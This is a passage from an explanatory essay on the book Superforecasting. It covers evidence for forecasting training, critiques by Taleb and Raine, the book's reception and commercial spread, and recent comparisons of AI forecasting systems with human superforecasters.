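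The researchers wanted to win a tournament, so they put everything they thought might help into one module and tested it as a whole. The study therefore cannot show which parts worked. The parts also do not match the commandments one for one, since no letter of CHAMPS KNOW stands for Fermi estimation or granularity.

Chang and colleagues looked for clues about the individual principles. In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes for the principles they had used. The table gives the average accuracy of the forecasts ticked for each principle. Scores are standardised for question difficulty, and lower is better.

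| Principle | Tagged explanations | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| **C**omparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| **H**unt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| **A**djust and update forecasts | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| **M**athematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| **P**ost-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| **S**elect the right questions | 330 | 0.26 |
| **K**now the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
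| **N**orms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| **O**ther perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| **W**ildcards and accidents | 400 | 0.40 |
| Control group (no tags) | 6,622 | 0.49 |

When the researchers analysed all ten tags together, only the tag for comparison classes, the GJP's name for the outside view, was associated with significantly better accuracy. The tags for post-mortems and other perspectives were associated with significantly worse accuracy.

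The result for post-mortems does not show that they do harm, because people usually hold one after a forecast has gone wrong, so the forecasters who used that tag were already in trouble. Any benefit would appear on later questions, which the forecaster will probably tag with something else. Similarly, forecasters may look for other perspectives mainly when they are stuck. The good result for comparison classes calls for the same caution, because the people who ticked that box may have been better forecasters anyway. To measure the effect of each principle, researchers would have to teach the principles separately to randomly chosen groups.

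The evidence on practice is less encouraging than the bicycle comparison suggests. Forecasters could see their scores and rankings, but a previous year in the tournament brought no significant improvement. Chang and colleagues report that "targeted practice" was associated with accuracy, but they measured practice by the number of forecasts a person made per question, so the finding may only reflect the known link between frequent updating and accuracy.

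### Triage and the limits of foresight

The first commandment tells readers to triage. Tetlock and Gardner advise skipping "clocklike" questions, which a simple rule of thumb can answer well enough, and "cloudlike" ones, which even elaborate statistical models can't answer. Who would win the 2028 US presidential election was a cloudlike question in 2015, as was who would win the 1952 election in 1940, when the eventual winner, Dwight Eisenhower, was an unknown colonel. Tetlock and Gardner thought the 2016 election was more tractable because even in March 2015 forecasters could narrow the field to a small set of plausible contenders, though few of those lists would have included Donald Trump.

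Triage, or choosing which questions to forecast, suits a tournament better than a government. The GJP's volunteers could choose their questions, and a forecaster who knows that an event has a 50% chance will still score 0.5 on it, so skipping it improves the average. A foreign ministry cannot skip a possible war because it is hard to predict. In the fourth year, the GJP changed its advice from choosing the right questions to choosing the right amount of effort for each, which is more useful to people who don't choose their own questions.

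IARPA had already done some triage. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), it picked events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. It avoided questions it considered too hard, such as whether the S&P 500 would rise the next day, or too easy, such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people the next day. The superforecasters earned their record on the questions in between, most of which closed within a year.

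In a passage AI Impacts quotes, Tetlock and Gardner concede that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study "declined toward chance five years out". They know of no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Their explanation is that small causes can have large, unpredictable effects, so errors grow with time.

The limit may depend on the subject. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) discusses long-range forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons and of changes to national borders. Experts were better than non-experts at telling real cases from false alarms on nuclear weapons over every forecast period, but they had no such consistent lead on borders. Experts can beat non-experts without being accurate, but the nuclear result suggests that knowledge keeps some of its value over long periods in some fields.

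The book proposes approaching large questions through clusters of small ones. Someone who wants to know whether a war in Korea is becoming more likely could ask whether the North will test a missile by June, or whether the two governments will hold talks. Forecasters can score their answers within months, but using those answers to answer the large question is harder. Suppose a missile test has an 80% chance if war is coming and a 60% chance if it is not. A test would then raise a 2% chance of war to only about 2.6%, and that estimate depends on the 80% and 60% figures, which no one can check quickly. When the book came out, Tetlock was planning to test the method.

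### Taleb and the size of disasters

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events, objects that yes-or-no accuracy can be almost irrelevant to what people stand to lose. He and Tetlock set out this distinction in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb illustrates it with a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of dropping by 10%. A rise is the better prediction, but the average outcome is a loss of 2.3%, so the trader is right to bet on a fall.

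The same problem arises with wars and epidemics. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that a war kills more than *x* people. A tournament can ask for *P*(*K*) at one threshold *K*, but the expected deaths from wars that pass the threshold are

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*

where the integral runs from *K* upwards and depends on how bad the worst wars get. Taleb is concerned with fat-tailed quantities, for which extreme values are common enough to dominate the total. In a standard model of them, *P*(*x*) falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α, and the average war that passes the threshold kills α/(α − 1) times *K*. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, that is 1,500 people if α is 3 and about 7,700 if α is 1.15. A forecast of 10% for passing the threshold could be exactly right in both cases.

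In the book, Tetlock and Gardner reply to Taleb that very few shocks are unimaginable beforehand. Officials had considered attacks with hijacked aircraft before 11 September 2001, for example. Even a complete surprise sets off slower events that forecasters can try to anticipate, such as the American invasion of Afghanistan. They add that history also changes through small steps, which matter a great deal when they accumulate. These are reasonable defences of ordinary forecasting, but they don't answer the point about the size of losses.

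The argument resumed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, criticised the use of single-number forecasts for such events. In the published version, they called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". Tetlock and colleagues answered that the programme had never tried to estimate extreme risks, and that the two approaches complement each other. Better forecasters raise fewer false alarms while catching the same number of real threats. In an illustration from Tetlock and colleagues, when both groups catch half the threats, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. Politicians can then decide how many false alarms to accept.

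Tetlock and colleagues also argue that even precaution requires judging probabilities, because otherwise anyone with a frightening story could block any new technology. But they concede that nobody has tested whether their methods help with extreme risks, and they expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, reject the proposed reconciliation. They read the 2013 paper as denying that the approaches are complementary, and Taleb gives this as his reason for refusing to take part in the IARPA tournament. They point out that a change can make disasters rarer but so much larger that the expected loss rises while *P*(*K*) falls. For wars and pandemics they put α well below 1, which makes the expected loss infinite in the model, though in practice the number of people alive limits it. They also ask why superforecasters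 aren't rich if they are so good. That is a weak test, since the tournament avoided questions like the next day's stock prices because almost nobody can do well on them.

Taleb is right that a good record on yes-or-no questions is no evidence of skill at judging how bad a disaster could be. But the probability still matters in his own formula. If the relative sizes of disasters stay the same and α is above 1, raising *P*(*K*) from 1% to 10% makes the expected loss ten times larger. A government preparing for a pandemic would want to know about such an increase, and would also need an estimate of the worst cases, which a tournament on yes-or-no questions cannot supply.

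### Raine and the passive forecaster

Suzanne Raine, a former British counter-terrorism official, thinks forecasting distracts from understanding the present and changing the future. In *Superforecasting will not save us*, written for Engelsberg Ideas in late 2022, she describes that summer's predictions of blackouts and gas rationing in Europe. By late October, governments had filled their gas stores to nearly 95% of capacity, and prices had fallen steeply. Mild weather helped, but so did the warnings, which were useful partly because they made the predicted shortages less likely.

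Her other main example is the debate in late 2021 over whether Russia would invade Ukraine. She argues that governments spent too much effort guessing what Vladimir Putin would do, when the possibility of an invasion was reason enough to plan how to prevent it. She would rather analysts ask what could change his mind and make conditional forecasts of what might follow from each course of action.

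Raine's argument depends on probabilities more than she acknowledges. Governments cannot plan for everything that is possible, and she herself writes that planning should begin by the time an event becomes more likely than not. Tetlock and colleagues make a similar point by asking what a president would have done differently in autumn 2019 if the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

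Her preference for conditional forecasts is harder to satisfy in a tournament. The GJP did ask some conditional questions, but a government that sends weapons never finds out what would have happened if it had not, so nobody can score the forecast for the option it rejected. A useful warning can also score badly. A forecaster who in August gave blackouts an 80% chance, and so persuaded a government to fill its gas stores, would have received a Brier score of 1.28 when no blackouts occurred.

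## Reception of the book and the spread of the word

Taleb and Raine doubted that forecasts like those in the book are very useful. Most early reviewers assumed they were and disagreed about how much the book added. Meanwhile, the word "superforecaster" spread, partly through the book, and its meaning became looser.

### Praise and reservations

In *Can You See the Future?*, a column for *The Wall Street Journal*, Zweig called *Superforecasting* the most important book on decision making since Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, then immediately disclosed that he had helped to write and edit Kahneman's book. Random House's page for the book, *Superforecasting* (2015), quotes the praise without the disclosure. Bryan Caplan, already a self-described Tetlock "fanboy", recommended on Econlib reading the book from cover to cover.

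*The Economist* concluded that prediction is "not only possible, it is teachable". Goforth (2021) reposted the passage in *Who is best at predicting the future*. The claim holds only in a modest sense, because the GJP's training closed only a small part of the gap between ordinary volunteers and superforecasters.

The economist Jason Collins had played a small part in the tournament for a rival team at George Mason University. Collins (2016), in *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, recommended the book but thought Tetlock's 2005 study was better and told people to read that first. He found some of the superforecasters' traits "a bit fluffy". He thought the evidence for their "growth mindset" showed only that they worked hard and tried to improve, and he preferred to call their "grit" conscientiousness. He also noticed that Tetlock had never tested his training against rival approaches,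 such as the simple rules of thumb favoured by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor was harsher about the book's originality. He estimated that 40% of it repeated *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and another 30% came from two other popular books, *The Wisdom of Crowds* and *How to Measure Anything*. He advised most people to read those three instead. He had become a superforecaster himself, which he said was largely because he could exploit weaknesses in the software that set prices in the GJP's prediction market without understanding the issues very well. He stopped doing well once the GJP fixed the software. Klaus Solberg Søilen, reviewing the book for the *Journal of Intelligence Studies in Business*, complained that it did not explain well enough how the GJP had beaten its competitors.

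Several readers questioned the claim that teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets. The Bayesian Investor review pointed out that the GJP's traders started each year with equal amounts of play money, so the good ones had little time to gain influence, while the algorithm for the teams gave more weight to people with good records. A commenter on Caplan's post added that the teams had been able to recruit the market's best traders. Tim Minto, the superforecaster from Vancouver, replied with results from the tournament's last year, most of which came too late for the book. The GJP had divided 260 superforecasters equally between teams and a market, and the teams' pooled forecasts still won. Another participant counted 111 questions on which the teams did better and 24 on which the market did. The equal division answers the objection about recruitment, but the GJP still statistically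 adjusted the teams' forecasts but not the market's prices.

Random House calls the book a *New York Times* bestseller, and *The Economist* named it one of the best books of the year. The publisher has not released sales figures, and no one appears to have published a count of how often "superforecaster" was used before and after the book came out in September 2015. The best evidence of the book's influence is therefore that some people who used the word named the book as their source.

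### A trademark and a management technique

Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the GJP, began operating in July 2015, two months before the book came out. It has turned "superforecaster" from a rank in a research contest into a professional title. The company owns the word as a trademark and sells forecasts, training and a monitoring service called FutureFirst, with the slogan "Stop guessing. Start Superforecasting." On its public website, Good Judgment Open, anyone can forecast and try to qualify as a superforecaster. The company also holds private workshops on the site, including one in which participants forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions (Good Judgment Open, 2024).

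Tetlock and Paul Schoemaker, who had advised the Good Judgment Project, presented the research to managers in *Harvard Business Review*. Their article, *Superforecasting* (2016), advises companies to concentrate on questions for which some data exist but judgment still matters, such as whether a drug in clinical trials will sell. Forecasts should have a deadline and a numerical probability. For example, a manager might give a new recruit an 80% chance of meeting her sales targets within a year. To expose overconfidence, staff can take a quiz in which they answer each question with a range they are 90% sure contains the true answer. They commonly find that half or more of their ranges miss it.

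Schoemaker and Tetlock write that an hour of training improved accuracy by about 14%, which is more than the book's 10%. Their own chart suggests where the number came from. Untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and trained ones 41%, and 41 is 14% larger than 36. But cutting the error of a random guess by 36% leaves 64% of it, and cutting it by 41% leaves 59%. Training therefore removed about 8% of the error that untrained forecasters still made:

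(0.64 − 0.59) / 0.64 ≈ 0.08

Their business examples also don't test the GJP's methods. One is a British bank that audited its bad loans to American cable companies after losing money in the early 1990s, and another is Susquehanna, a trading firm founded by poker players, which makes new recruits play poker on company time. Schoemaker and Tetlock acknowledge that companies had only recently begun to apply many of the principles. They also encourage companies to look for "natural forecasters" among their staff, treating superforecasting as a talent that employers can spot before anyone has scored a forecast.

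Financial journalists have used the word more loosely still. The interactive investor article *How to become a superforecaster and beat Wall Street* offers five steps that it credits to Tetlock's book. The article clearly shows the book's influence, but the research did not show that superforecasters can beat Wall Street, since the tournament avoided questions about the next day's stock prices.

The *Financial Times* tested Good Judgment's superforecasters on what the Federal Reserve would do with interest rates. In July 2024 the newspaper's data journalist Joel Suss reported that they had consistently done better than financial markets, according to the company's *Alternative data*. In early 2025 he found that they had been 30% more accurate on average than futures prices over 2024 and the start of 2025, according to Good Judgment's summary of his follow-up. The company's *Monetary Policy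 Radar* reports that they were still ahead when he checked again that October.

This record is better evidence than most advertising, because an outside newspaper scored the forecasts and the lead lasted. But the sample is small. The Fed makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, and many of them are easy to predict by the day they are made, so a few surprises can decide the comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the betting market Kalshi's own lead over other forecasters came from a single Fed meeting in September 2024.

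Press coverage has sometimes treated probability forecasts as simply right or wrong. *The Economist*, which publishes the company's forecasts for the year ahead, reported that all eight for 2023 had been correct. A single event cannot show whether a probability was correct, so this can only mean that the outcome the superforecasters thought most likely happened each time. If they had given each of those outcomes an 80% chance, and the events were independent, the probability of all eight happening would have been only 17%, so even good forecasters should expect some of the outcomes they think most likely not to happen.

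### Government

In December 2019 a CIA analyst writing as "Bobby W." urged the US intelligence agencies to study the research on superforecasters and to use people with their traits. The agencies had paid for that research through IARPA, so the idea could have reached them without the bestselling book. The book also had military readers. Blount had retired from the Royal Air Force and worked at Britain's centre for military concepts and doctrine before reviewing it for an RAF journal, in a piece titled *Superforecasting*.

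The book was most conspicuous in politics in February 2020, when Andrew Sabisky, a Downing Street adviser whom the press described as a superforecaster, resigned after reports of his past remarks on race and eugenics. When journalists questioned Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, he told them to read "Philip Tetlock's Superforecasters" rather than listen to "political pundits who don't know what they're talking about". Cummings, who got the title wrong, cited the book to argue about whom to trust and did not mention scoring anyone's forecasts.

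The American and British governments have both run forecasting programmes. The US Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which the GJP's forecasters were compared with, opened in 2010, five years before the book was published, and closed in 2020. Britain launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal platform for officials, in April 2020, soon after Cummings's remark, but there is no public evidence that the remark led to it. Both programmes pooled forecasts from many officials, which is closer to how the GJP won the tournament than hiring a few gifted individuals would be.

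### Rationalists and effective altruists

Scott Alexander reviewed the book on Slate Star Codex for readers in the rationalist community, which had grown up around the website LessWrong and its essays on probability and bias. He said the book drew on the same research tradition and would teach these readers little they didn't already know, but would be useful to anyone who needed a "high-status and official-looking book" to justify those ideas. He looked forward to quoting Tetlock at critics. After readers objected that the review was too dismissive, he added that the GJP's evidence was important, but that people who knew the techniques could get it faster from a study or an article.

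People reposted the book's commandments on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. The book mainly gave these readers an authority to cite. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruism movement, supported Tetlock's later research and the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit where he is president.

Effective altruists also wanted forecasts of dangers that might be decades away, especially from AI. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, published its review of the GJP's evidence in 2019 as a guide to good forecasting practice. Those practices may well help with long-range forecasts, but the tournament's accuracy figures do not show how accurate such forecasts would be, because most of its questions closed within a year.

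In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters made much longer-range forecasts. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI specialist. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

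People in debates about AI often cite superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk as the view of those with the best forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives little reason to prefer those estimates on that ground. On 38 questions that closed by mid-2025, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. These results do not settle who is right about extinction, but they undercut the assumption that a superforecaster's estimate deserves more weight whatever the subject.

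### "AI superforecasters"

By 2026, people were using "superforecaster" for software. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) defines an AI superforecaster as an AI model, usually a general one such as ChatGPT or Claude, that someone has adapted for forecasting. This typically involves a program that leads the model through a long research process. The definition doesn't require a model to rank in any top percentage of forecasters. Ten years earlier, Alexander had objected to treating the top 2% of forecasters as a natural category.

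Alexander asked one such system, made by FutureSearch, how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It divided the work among several AI agents and answered 7%, citing 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. The three forecasts are strikingly similar, but they could all be wrong.

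ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares many such forecasts with what happened. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best AI model. In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI as the best of them. That system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one between them 41% of the time.

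In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports forecasting scores on a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to every question earns 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster who put 68.9% on the right answer every time would match the superforecasters, so neither they nor the AI systems are close to predicting perfectly.

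The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems answered different questions, and the institute adjusted statistically for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas the company's teams discuss questions and revise their answers. The company has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair, since the GJP's experiments found that teamwork and updating were associated with accuracy.

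Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price along with the question. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August no forecaster on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters therefore share this weakness, and an AI's lead on these questions may be little evidence of its independent judgment.

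A more recent comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that pays a team of experienced forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer the same questions as AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how the best bots scored against the Pros each season. A negative score means the Pros won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
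| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer. Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup on 20 August, while it was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best humans.

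Together these results show that AI systems now match very good human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions. No one has yet run the same test against superforecasters working in teams. The closest comparison, described by Good Judgment, is one the *Financial Times* made on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. The AI system did no better than the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better than both.

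AI systems have been weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought top superforecasters were better at these. He also writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.
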